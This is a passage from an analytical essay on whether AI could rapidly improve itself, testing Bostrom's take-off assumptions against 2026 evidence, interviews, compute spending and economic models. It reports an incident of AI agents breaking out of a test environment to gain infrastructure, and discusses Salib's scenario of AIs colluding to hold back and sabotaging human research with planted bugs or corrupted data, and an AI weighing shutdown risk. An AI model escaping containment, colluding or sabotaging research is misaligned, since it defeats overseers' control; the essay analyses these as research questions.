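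Researchers have described the same gap in interviews. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at a frontier AI company, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. The interviewers asked whether AI would automate AI research and what that would look like, how companies would use such systems, and what the risks and remedies were. They also often asked what evidence would change the researcher's mind.

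Seventeen participants described a similar path, in which AI first helps with programming, then takes on parts of a research project, and finally runs whole projects. Only two participants clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Two of these fifteen thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since a model can easily produce many ideas. A PhD student argued that most research ideas are mediocre, a few matter enormously, and even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise those few.

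The interviewees disagreed about how serious this obstacle is. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automation through gradual improvement, while academics more often expected to need a conceptual breakthrough. Company researchers have seen more of the recent progress first-hand, but their firms gain from high expectations. One academic, for his part, described scepticism as part of academic culture. The study can't show which view is more common in the field, because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part and the selection wasn't random. The interviews also predate nearly all of the acceleration that METR measured.

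Of the three figures, the speed-up of progress is closest to what Bostrom's equation describes, because it measures how fast the systems improve. People also confuse it with how much faster researchers feel they work. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic staff said that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work on average, while METR estimated that the company's progress was only twice as fast.

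Such self-reports may be unreliable. In an early-2025 trial, open-source programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but their tasks had taken 19% longer (METR 2026, February update). METR believes that AI has probably sped programmers up more since then, but its newer data are too weak to show by how much. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and how Anthropic had framed the questions.

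The poll might still be roughly right, because a twofold speed-up in progress can require a far greater speed-up of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubling. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. The reasoning has three steps:

1. Models get better both because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better algorithms. If each source supplied half the progress and computing power kept growing at its old rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
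2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' time and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the researchers speed up, they have to speed up by the square of the desired gain, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so after several months the necessary speed-up is higher still. Cotra's very uncertain estimate is about 10.

Cotra notes that this is surprisingly close to the staff's figure of 12. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both numbers are very uncertain and the model's assumptions are simple. Under Greenblatt's formula, which Kwa uses, a speed-up of only 3.5 is enough to double the pace of research and development. Still, both calculations support the point that researchers can become several times faster while progress only doubles.

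### Where developers stand relative to the crossover

METR's two estimates allow a rough calculation of AI's share of the progress. Set Anthropic's old rate of progress at 1 and assume, as a simplification, that AI contributed almost nothing to it. If the rate is now 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI contributes 0.8 and everything else contributes 1.2. AI's share is then 40%, below Bostrom's crossover of 50%. The table repeats the calculation for the other rates that METR said wouldn't surprise it.

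| Rate compared with before October 2025 | AI's share if it caused 80% of the increase | AI's share if it caused all of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 18% | 23% |
| 2 times | 40% | 50% |
| 3 times | 53% | 67% |

If AI gets 80% of the credit, it passes the crossover when the rate reaches about 2.7 times the old one. If it gets all the credit, it reaches the crossover at exactly twice the old rate, which is also Anthropic's threshold. But Anthropic's policy requires only that automation plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, so the company can meet its threshold before it reaches the crossover. On these numbers, Anthropic was probably a little short of the crossover in October 2026, although METR's range includes values on both sides of it. The calculation doesn't cover other developers.

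This method treats the rate of progress as a measure of effort, which works only if recalcitrance hasn't changed. If each advance now takes more work than the last, doubling the rate took more than twice the effort, and the AI's share of the effort is higher than its share of the progress. Effort and progress can change by very different amounts. *Superintelligence 6* gives the example of renewable energy, where government funding rose steeply around 1980 but the trends in several measures of technical progress barely changed.

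The answer depends even more on what the forecaster counts. If AI deserves all the credit for a doubling, its share of progress is 50%. Its share of the research labour is 72% if it made researchers 3.5 times as productive, as Greenblatt's formula implies, and 90% with Cotra's factor of 10. A forecaster could use the same evidence to place Anthropic at the crossover or far beyond it.

The figures differ because people and AI depend on each other, whereas Bostrom's equation adds their efforts together. On METR's central estimates, removing the AI would cut Anthropic's progress by 40%. If the contributions added up, removing the people and every other outside input would cut it by the remaining 60% and leave the AI improving itself at 80% of the company's old pace. METR's finding about autonomous work suggests that the real loss would be much greater, since AI can't yet do the most important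 parts of the job alone. A factor of 10 in labour means that AI makes people work ten times as fast, so the gain would disappear if they all left.

So a developer can pass the crossover, on some measure, long before its AI could continue the work without people. Anyone who uses the first part of the assumption has to show that the AI could continue alone, and a high share of code, labour or progress isn't enough to show that.

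The gap may close quickly. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. He also quotes the writer Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that judging ideas will be automated about as fast as writing code has been. If judging ideas takes longer to automate, the remaining human work will limit the speed-up, however good the AI becomes at everything else.

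## Finding out how much of an AI's capability goes into improving AI

An AI that could continue its own development without people might still spend most of its time on other work. The second part of Bostrom's assumption rules this out. It sets s, the share of the AI's capability that goes into self-improvement, to 1. How realistic that is depends on who chooses the share. In 2026 the developers chose it, because they owned or rented the computers and decided what to run on them. Philosophers have mostly written about an AI that chooses the share itself.

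### Why an AI might choose to improve itself

More ability helps with almost any goal. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that sufficiently advanced goal-seeking systems of any design will tend to improve themselves. It calls this tendency a drive, meaning only that the tendency will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) derives similar drives from the need for resources. Most goals require materials and computing power, and more of them usually allows a better result.

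In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom argues that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones, which he calls instrumental convergence. He expects cognitive enhancement to be especially valuable to an agent that has almost unlimited goals and could become the first superintelligence, because it could then shape the future as it liked. Some other agents gain little from extra intelligence. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain.

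These arguments address whether an AI would improve itself, but the assumption is about how much of its capability it would use to do so. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, says that AIs that can improve themselves "probably will". A forecaster can agree and still expect an AI to use only 5% of its capability that way. Omohundro (2007) comes closer to addressing the amount, arguing that self-improving systems end up allocating their resources by a universal principle with roots in microeconomics. The usual rule in microeconomics is to put each resource where an extra unit of it achieves the most. By that rule, s equals 1 only while self-improvement is the best use of even the AI's last unit of capability.

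Real systems have begun to show something like these drives. METR and Redwood Research investigated an incident in 2026 in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment. Cotra, who worked on the investigation, said in a September interview that the agents had tried hard to get better internet infrastructure, often because they expected it to be generally useful. This supports instrumental convergence, but the incident can't be used to estimate s because the agents were gathering resources for their tasks, not redesigning themselves.

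### How long an AI should invest before producing anything

A simple model shows when it makes sense for an AI to use all its capability to improve itself. Suppose the AI's goal is to produce as many paperclips as possible over the next T years. It uses a share s of its capability to improve itself and the rest to make paperclips. Recalcitrance is a constant k, so the AI's capability grows at the rate s/k.

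At time t, the AI can use one unit of capability for one day either to make a day's worth of paperclips or to improve itself. Improving itself adds 1/k units of capability (with k in days), which can make paperclips for the remaining T − t days. That yields (T − t)/k days' worth of paperclips, which is more than one day's worth as long as more than k days remain. So the AI should set s to 1 until k days before the end, and then to 0.

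With k = 1 year and T = 10 years, the AI invests fully for nine years and makes paperclips only in the tenth. By then its capability has grown by a factor of e^9, or about 8,100, so in the final year it makes as many paperclips as the original AI would have made in about 8,100 years. It would have made ten years' worth if it had never invested, and about 147 years' worth if it had split its capability evenly between investing and making paperclips throughout.

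The second part of the assumption would hold exactly for those nine years. A thousandfold rise takes only 6.9k, so the take-off would finish before the AI made any paperclips. But this depends on how T compares with k. If the deadline is less than k away, the AI should never work on improving itself. For example, if k is a year, an AI with a week to finish a task has no reason to start.

Diminishing returns shorten the investment phase. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, as Benthall proposes, an AI that puts all its capability into improving itself gains the same amount of capability every year instead of growing exponentially. With the same ten years and initial pace, the AI should stop investing after four and a half years, when it is only 5.5 times as capable as at the start.

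A risk of shutdown has less effect than one might expect. If the AI in the original example faced a constant 39% chance of shutdown each year, it should still invest for about 8.6 years. Investing would never be worthwhile only if the yearly chance exceeded 63%. A high discount rate, which Bostrom lists among the reasons a superintelligence might leave a technology undeveloped, has the same effect. But the risk is unlikely to be constant, because it depends on what the AI does. This AI would use expensive computers for nine years and deliver nothing, so its owner would probably switch it off long before then.

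A need for income limits the share of its capability, s, that an AI can put into improving itself. If it has to use half its capability to earn its running costs, s can't be above 0.5. But if it earns more than it needs and buys extra computers, the paid work indirectly improves it.

Rivals can raise or lower the share of its capability that an AI puts into improving itself. If a rival will probably take the AI's resources in two years, T is effectively two years, and the AI in the example should invest for only one. If whichever AI is most capable in two years will win everything, the AI in the example should invest for the full two years.

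### Why an AI might not want a successor

The model assumes that the improved AI will still have the goal of making paperclips. If its goals might change, investing is a gamble.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers uses "defeater" for anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Situational defeaters include disasters and shortages of energy. Motivational defeaters are cases where a system could build a successor but isn't inclined to. Chalmers thinks these are the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion, though far from certain. People might design AIs not to want successors, or an AI might be intelligent enough to realise that a successor isn't in its interests.

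Chalmers also considers the reply that a single AI that greatly values creating better ones would be enough to start the process. He accepts this if that AI is the first to exceed human intelligence. If it comes later, the AIs that already exist might stop it.

The law professor Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, develops the point about interests into a full argument. People have reason to fear a more capable AI whose goals conflict with theirs, and Salib argues that an AI has the same reason to fear its successor. (He uses words like "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-directed system would act.) Suppose an AI that makes paperclips builds a more capable one:

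- If it gives the successor a different goal, such as collecting steel, the successor might dismantle the original's hardware for the metal.
- If it copies its own objective into the successor, and that objective rewards each system only for the paperclips it makes itself, the two will compete for resources.
- If both systems share a single objective, they can still learn different goals from it. The original might have come to value bending metal, while the successor discovers that casting is more efficient and comes to value that.

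Researchers call the problem in the last case goal misgeneralization and have observed it in real systems. Salib describes an AI that learned to open chests with keys in an environment that always had more chests than keys. When researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

Salib then considers the order in which an AI will acquire three abilities. He thinks recognising the risk is the easiest, since most people can follow the argument. Improving AI also takes expertise in machine learning. Alignment, here meaning giving the successor the right goals, is the hardest, because there are many more ways to build a capable AI than to build one with exactly the goals its creator wants. An AI that acquires the abilities in this order will recognise the danger before it can improve itself, and will wait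 until it has solved alignment. Salib therefore predicts that AI capability will plateau at roughly human level, at least if the AIs have any influence over whether they are improved.

In Bostrom's terms, s would stay near 0 during the plateau and could then jump to 1. If the argument is right, there would be a delay of unknown length, and the assumption could still hold afterwards.

One objection is that an AI can improve without building a successor that has new goals, by copying itself or running on faster computers. Salib answers that copies with self-centred goals would compete with the original, and that running much faster might change an AI's priorities. He adds that an AI might have to build a chip factory, which people would be more likely to notice. These answers are weaker than the rest of his case. He concedes that better hardware is a fairly low-risk improvement, and an AI could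 rent computers instead of building a factory. His argument is also weak against simple efficiency gains, such as code that gives the same answers with fewer calculations.

An AI could also modify itself gradually and stop if its goals began to change. In a shorter version of the paper, Salib replies that once the goals had changed, the AI would want to keep the new ones. It would therefore have to detect the change just before it happened, which he doubts it could do without thoroughly understanding its own workings.

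Even if most AIs were cautious, the ones that didn't care about preserving their goals could still improve themselves. Salib thinks the first few AIs capable of self-improvement could agree to hold back, perhaps by showing one another their code. They might even sabotage human research by planting bugs or corrupting data. This would work only if all of them were cautious, and a developer that discovered the sabotage would probably retrain or replace them.

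The evidence from 2026 doesn't fit Salib's prediction well. He notes that GPT-4 could already explain why an AI should be wary of a more capable one, yet METR found that Anthropic's far more advanced models help to build their successors. Salib exempts AI systems that are unaware of their own goals and that people use as tools to improve AI. Today's models are much more general than such tools, but they may not have stable goals that a successor could threaten. His argument would apply better to an independent AI with long-term goals, but no such AI has yet been available to test it.

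### How developers divide their computing power

As long as developers control the computers, the share of an AI's capability that goes into improving AI depends on business decisions. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its computing power in 2025 about evenly between inference (running finished models for users) and research and development, which includes training new models. Research and development had a larger share in 2024, when OpenAI spent about $5 billion on it and $2 billion on inference, by Epoch AI's estimate.

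Anthropic's stock market filing showed a computing bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026. Most of that went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

Only forecasts exist for how a company would divide its computing power once AIs have taken over its research. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, allocates 5–10% to running the AI researchers, 35% to their experiments, 20% to generating training data, and about 20% each to training runs and outside customers.

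| Company and period | Research and training | Serving customers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about 70% | about 30% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | most | less than a third |
| Leading company in AI 2027's forecast | about 80% | about 20% |

The figure in the middle column usually overstates s, because much of the computing power it counts doesn't run a finished AI. When researchers train a small model to test an idea, the existing AI contributes only if it designed the test or analyses the result. Such experiments take up most of OpenAI's research computing. Epoch AI found that final training runs were a small part of research spending at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

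A better measure of s is the share of the computing power running finished models that goes to AI research. In AI 2027's forecast, AIs doing research use 5–10% of the company's computing power and customers use 20%, so s is between 20% and 33%. If writing training data for the next model also counts as self-improvement, s rises to between 56% and 60%. So s is well below 1 even in a scenario of very rapid progress, at a company that devotes four fifths of its computing power to research. The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic don't separate the AI's own research work from experiments and training, so they don't allow a comparable estimate.

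A low share doesn't necessarily mean slow progress, because revenue from customers pays for research. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). If all of it came from serving customers, each dollar spent on computing power for them brought in more than five dollars, before staff and other costs. If Anthropic had stopped serving customers to raise s, it would have lost the money that pays for its research. At OpenAI, the share for research fell between 2024 and 2025, but Epoch AI projected that research spending would rise from about $5 billion to about $9 billion.

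The gain from raising the share is also limited. A company that raises s from 0.5 to 1 doubles the AI's research effort, but can't raise s any further. Acquiring more computers could increase the effort much more. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025.

### Pauses

Developers can also stop the work. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. In August it had announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Bostrom's assumption does not allow for such pauses, because it keeps s at 1 throughout.

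A pause of this length matters little in a slow or moderate take-off. Eleven days is 3% of a year, so an AI that otherwise applied all its intelligence to self-improvement would still apply an average of 97% over the year. In a fast take-off with k = 1 day, the pause would last longer than the seven days needed for a thousandfold rise in intelligence, but the developers would have to notice the take-off and act within the first day or two. OpenAI now has a system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. If k were 10 seconds, the AI's intelligence would rise 33-fold in that time.

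Competition makes long pauses harder. Chalmers asked cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, whether the government might prevent the creation of a human-level AI because of the risk of an intelligence explosion. They agreed that it wouldn't, since a foreign power would then be more likely to build one first. OpenAI's pauses show that a developer will stop for a week or two despite rivals, but they are weak evidence that it would stop for a year.

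### Whether general ability brings skill at AI research

Even if s is 1, Bostrom's calculation requires each unit of intelligence to yield the same amount of useful research. Chalmers's closely related proportionality thesis is that greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument for an intelligence explosion.

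The thesis could fail because of diminishing returns, as when Yudkowsky's process dies out. In Chalmers's example, successive generations improve by 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, and the AI never becomes more than about 21% more intelligent than it was at the start.

The thesis could also fail because design skill and intelligence differ. Chalmers defends it by comparing the computing pioneer Alan Turing with an average person. He suggests that a fairly small difference in their capacity for design explains why Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing important. This supports the view that design skill matters a great deal, but it doesn't show that general intelligence provides that skill, since plenty of very intelligent people couldn't have designed a computer.

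Chalmers solves this by removing intelligence from the argument. An explosion requires only an ability, G, that makes systems proportionately better at creating systems with more of it. Programming might be such an ability. Other abilities will then improve only as far as they depend on G. Suppose a hundredfold rise in scientific ability required a thousandfold rise in programming ability. With constant recalcitrance, the rise in scientific ability would take 6.9k instead of 4.6k. A forecaster can make the third part of the assumption true by defining I as skill at AI research, but then has to show separately that the AI will also become better at science, strategy or anything else in the forecast.

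The value of extra intelligence also depends on how many research ideas are any good. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models research as a search through hypotheses. A researcher picks the best available hypothesis with probability β, which represents intelligence, and otherwise picks at random. If a random pick succeeds with probability r, the chance of success at each step is

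β + (1 − β)r

If almost every idea is bad, so that r is close to 0, a researcher with a β of 0.9 makes progress nine times as fast as one with a β of 0.1. The advantage falls to 4.8 times if one idea in ten is good, and to 1.7 times if half are. The PhD student in Field and colleagues' interviews who thought that only a few research ideas matter was in effect describing a low r, where intelligence helps most. But even a perfect researcher, with a β of 1, is at most 11% faster than one with a β of 0.9, because intelligence in this model only improves the choice among existing ideas.

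An AI's skill at AI research could also grow faster than its general ability, because developers can train models specifically to program and run experiments. But if the AI remained poor at choosing what to research, a forecast based on its test scores would overestimate how much it could contribute to its own design.

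## Finding out what improvement needs besides intelligence

An AI could work alone, spend all its capability on AI research and be very good at it, yet still improve slowly. It might run short of data or computing power, or have to wait months for a training run to finish. A shortage slows the take-off more if the AI can't get far without the missing input than if that input merely adds to the AI's effort.

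### Additional and required inputs

A bakery can use both additional and required inputs. If a neighbour supplies 20 finished loaves a day, those loaves are an additional input, because the bakery has 20 more to sell however many it bakes itself. The oven is a required input, because without it the bakers produce only dough. A hundred bakers sharing one oven won't make a hundred times as much bread as one baker.

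But bakers can partly make up for a lack of ovens by working through the night, packing the ovens more tightly or switching to flatbreads that bake in five minutes. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, written σ, to measure how easily one input replaces another. When wages rise by 10% relative to the price of ovens, bakeries that want to keep costs down will use about 5% more ovens per baker if σ is 0.5, and about 20% more if σ is 2.

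A standard formula gives the output Y from labour L and equipment K. With equal weight on each, it is

Y = [½L^ρ + ½K^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

In AI research, L is the work of human and AI researchers, K is computing power for experiments, and Y is the pace of progress. If σ is below 1 and K stays at 1 while L grows without limit, progress approaches a ceiling of 2^(σ/(1 − σ)) times its original pace.

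| σ | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 4.5 times | 5 times |
| 0.8 | 8 times | 16 times |
| 0.9 | 17 times | 512 times |
| 1 | 32 times | none |
| 2 | 266 times | none |
| Infinite | 500 times | none |

In the bottom row the inputs add up, as in Bostrom's sum of the three sources of optimization power. The top row matches Amdahl's law for a project in which AI speeds up half the work. There is a ceiling if σ is just below 1 but not if it is just above, though this difference matters much less over the first thousandfold increase in labour.

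An increase of that size is possible. Leading developers employ thousands of researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that one leading developer has enough computing power to run the equivalent of at least several million top researchers once AIs reach expert level, if those AIs cost no more to run than today's.

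### Benthall's argument about data

Benthall argues that an AI can't improve far without data from outside. The argument concentrates on prediction and has four steps.

1. Becoming more intelligent in any field, including AI design, partly means getting better at predicting what will happen in it. If prediction is hard to improve, then so is intelligence.
2. An ideal predictor follows Bayes' theorem, P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) ÷ P(D). Here P(H) is the prior, the probability of a hypothesis before the data D arrive, and P(H|D) is its probability afterwards.
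3. A system that works this way can improve its accuracy, its speed, its prior or its data.
4. Accuracy and speed have ceilings, reasoning alone can't improve the prior, and data have to come from the world.

No calculation can be more accurate than one that follows the theorem exactly. Real systems use approximations, so they can improve up to that limit. Their maximum speed depends on the hardware. A better prior gives more probability to the truth from the start, but only evidence could give an AI grounds for changing its prior, and the prior is by definition what it believes before seeing any evidence.

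Data have no such ceiling. But to collect more, an AI has to interact with whatever it is trying to predict, and how hard that is depends on its surroundings. Benthall therefore lists the recalcitrance of data as unknown. If each useful new piece of data is harder to find than the last, recalcitrance rises with intelligence, and an explosion may become very unlikely.

The argument establishes that ceilings exist, but a forecaster also needs to know how far away they are. Recalcitrance that is infinite at a ceiling can still be low on the way there. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that software could become about a trillion times as efficient before it reached physical limits. They suppose that the first AI to match top human experts will take 10^29 calculations to train, while a person learns with about 10^24. Matching the efficiency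 of human learning would therefore be a 100,000-fold improvement, and they guess that a further ten-million-fold improvement is possible.

A trillionfold gain is 40 doublings, four times as many as in a thousandfold rise. The estimate is very uncertain, but even if it is a million times too high, 20 doublings remain. Recent progress also suggests the ceiling isn't close. According to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

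Some parts of the software are much closer to their limits. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, perfecting it can at most double its speed. Amdahl's law applies here too, because the processes that AI can't improve limit how efficient the whole can become. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause growth spurts, in which progress accelerates while AI improves the easy parts, then stalls on the rest.

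### Data that an AI can make for itself

Developers have trained their models mainly on text from the internet and on examples written by experts. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. People may also struggle to write useful examples for an AI that is better than they are.

In mathematics and programming, developers have found a way to rely less on both. A model attempts many problems, a computer checks each attempt, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. The improved model can then try harder problems. A proof checker suits this method well because it can test a formal proof with little computation and without a person reading it.

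In one sense, a model that learns from its own checked proofs escapes Benthall's argument, because it improves its accuracy, in Benthall's terms, without gathering anything from the outside world. This is possible because real systems are far from ideal. An ideal predictor would already know everything that follows from its axioms, so it would learn nothing from a checked proof. Accuracy still has a limit, but in mathematics that limit may be very high.

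The method works less well where checking is slow or unreliable. In biology, an AI may have to wait for a laboratory to test its idea, and the result may be ambiguous. AI research is somewhere in between. An agent can change a training method, run it and see whether the new model scores higher, all on the company's computers. But each check uses computing power, and a high score doesn't prove that the idea was worth pursuing. So an AI that makes its own data can depend less on the internet but need more computing power.

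An AI might therefore become superhuman at research it can check easily long before it does in other areas. Cunningham and colleagues model this possibility by separating a narrow capability, which improves algorithms, from a broad one, which is useful in the wider economy. The narrow capability can accelerate alone if a shortage of data holds back the broad one. They also cite an argument that most algorithmic progress consists of learning more from the same data, in which case data may not become a bottleneck.

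### Fodor on testing and construction

James Fodor's *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* (December 2018) argues that research and construction take too long for a take-off of hours or days. Some of its objections concern an AI's ability to improve itself, while others concern the AI's ability to gain power in the world afterwards, which is a separate question from how long the take-off lasts.

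Fodor expects a superintelligent system to have many specialised subsystems, and says that getting them to work together without one dominating or slowing down the rest would take a lot of trial and error. Adding hardware might not help quickly either. Many algorithms run faster on more processors only after someone has divided them into steps that can run in parallel, and an AI with limited hardware could give only limited help with this.

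Fodor also doubts Bostrom's idea of a hardware overhang, because developers of a promising AI would already be using nearly all the hardware they could get. Fodor responds to Bostrom's example of an AI that absorbs a library in weeks by arguing that how fast an AI takes in data is weak evidence of how long it takes anyone to design a better AI.

The point about subsystems has the same weakness as Hanson's point about thousands of modules, since developers now train large networks as a whole. Developers have also learned to run AI on huge numbers of chips in parallel. But organising the research might pose a similar difficulty. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that research is limited by whichever is scarcer, researchers or ways to divide up and coordinate their work. Coordination has usually improved fast enough in the past, but it might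 not keep up if a company suddenly had a thousand times as many researchers.

Fodor is probably right that developers use most of their own hardware, but other people's hardware is a possible overhang. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A successful developer could buy or rent a larger share without waiting for new chips. OpenAI's share was 10–15%, so its computing power could have grown at most seven- to tenfold this way.

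The strongest of these objections is that testing takes time. Training a leading model can take three months or more, so a fast take-off in Bostrom's sense would have to finish in less time than one such training run. Davidson and colleagues consider a take-off of days very unlikely for this reason and because computing power is limited.

Developers can shorten the wait by continuing to improve a model after its main training, for example by giving it better tools, and they can test some of these improvements within a day. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that selected techniques of this kind improved models as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. More efficient training would also shorten the wait, because a new model would reach a given level sooner. Chan and colleagues find no direct evidence of how far either approach could go.

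Fodor argues that a superintelligent AI would need new technologies to gain power, and that it would have to test them on real physical systems because simulating most such systems takes far too much computing. It would also need energy, raw materials, factories, permits and lawyers, which could take years or decades to put in place.

In the comments, Denkenberger cites Yudkowsky's scenario in which an AI emails DNA sequences to a laboratory, receives the proteins by post and has advanced nanotechnology a few days later. Fodor replies that the amounts would be small and that producing more would require laboratories. Their dispute is about an AI that is already superintelligent. Construction delays lengthen the take-off itself only if the AI needs new facilities, such as chip factories and data centres, to improve.

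### Whether researchers can replace computing power

AI researchers find out what works mainly by running experiments, which need computing power. Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint on faster progress.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) contains some indirect evidence that computing power is scarce. In August 2026, the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by 59%, but teams working on other models took up about 85% of what this freed. If those teams had already had all they could use, much of the freed computing power would have stood idle. OpenAI's researchers also ran a record number of experiments per person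 that month. They were using AI agents far more than before, but they also had more computing power, so the record doesn't show how much the agents contributed.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI research. They used 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They took headcounts from a business database, wages mostly from financial statements and job advertisements, and training compute and chip rental prices from Epoch AI.

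Their method follows the same logic as the bakery. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the companies' response should reveal how easily one replaces the other. The first version of the model is

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

where K is research computing power, H is the number of employees, w is the wage and r is the price of computing power. The estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which means that the two replace each other easily.

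The second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, so each experiment takes more computing power as the largest models grow. Under this assumption, the estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. σ can't be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

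A simplified example shows how the same data can give both answers. Suppose computing power becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, the largest models grow a hundredfold, and a company with an unchanged staff buys a hundred times as much research computing. In the first version, computing power per researcher has risen a hundredfold in response to a tenfold fall in its relative price, so σ is 2. In the second, a near-frontier experiment (one close in size to the largest training runs) has become ten times as expensive relative to wages, but the company runs as many per researcher as before, so σ is 0.

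Neither version is convincing. If the first were correct, adding the size of training runs to the equation shouldn't have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed enormously. The first estimate also falls from above 1 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing power differently, although they describe the result as similar.

The second version has a more basic problem, because Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research computing. They assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, so the number of near-frontier experiments is the same for every company in every year. The estimate of −0.10 therefore reflects only how headcounts changed with prices and training compute, and Whitfill and Wu concede that it could be badly wrong.

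The ratio is also in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed the same over time, because it would change only the constant in the equation, but nobody has shown that the ratio did stay the same. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the pair's earlier findings inconclusive.

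The answer matters in their model. Suppose hardware is fixed and AI can do everything a human researcher does. If σ is above 1, a software intelligence explosion is possible, provided that discoveries don't become harder too quickly. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires discoveries to become easier so fast that human researchers alone could have produced one. Whitfill and Wu think this is fairly implausible.

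Computing power can slow progress even when σ is exactly 1 and there is no ceiling. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, consider a case where computing power has a weight of about two thirds. A thousandfold rise in research labour then makes research only ten times as fast, compared with 32 times in the table. By their estimate, this cuts the returns to research effort to about a third, which is too low for progress to keep accelerating by itself.

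### Fewer, smaller and cheaper experiments

A better researcher might learn more from the same computing power. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes this point in reply to Epoch AI, which took a σ of 0.7 from American manufacturing. With that value, even an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers could make progress only about five or six times as fast. Forethought finds a maximum speed-up below 10 times implausible and doubts one below 30. It points out that such researchers could choose better ideas, design better experiments, run them at a smaller scale and stop the unpromising ones early. A washing-machine factory has no close equivalent of these options.

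Forethought also objects to borrowing the figure for other reasons. Economists usually estimate σ where the ratio of labour to equipment varies only about twofold, so their estimates may not hold when labour grows a thousandfold. The estimates measure the effect of having more workers, whereas an AI would also become smarter and faster. And σ tends to be higher over long periods, because people find new ways to work with what they have, as the bakers did with flatbreads. AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks.

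Experiments can also come to need less computing power. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation of a "compute multiplier", an improvement that reduces the computing power needed to train a model. With a fourfold multiplier, 25 units of computing power can train a model that used to take 100. Anthropic expects Claude to find such multipliers by itself. If each experiment needs a quarter of the computing power, the same computers can run four times as many, so the number of experiments can grow without more hardware.

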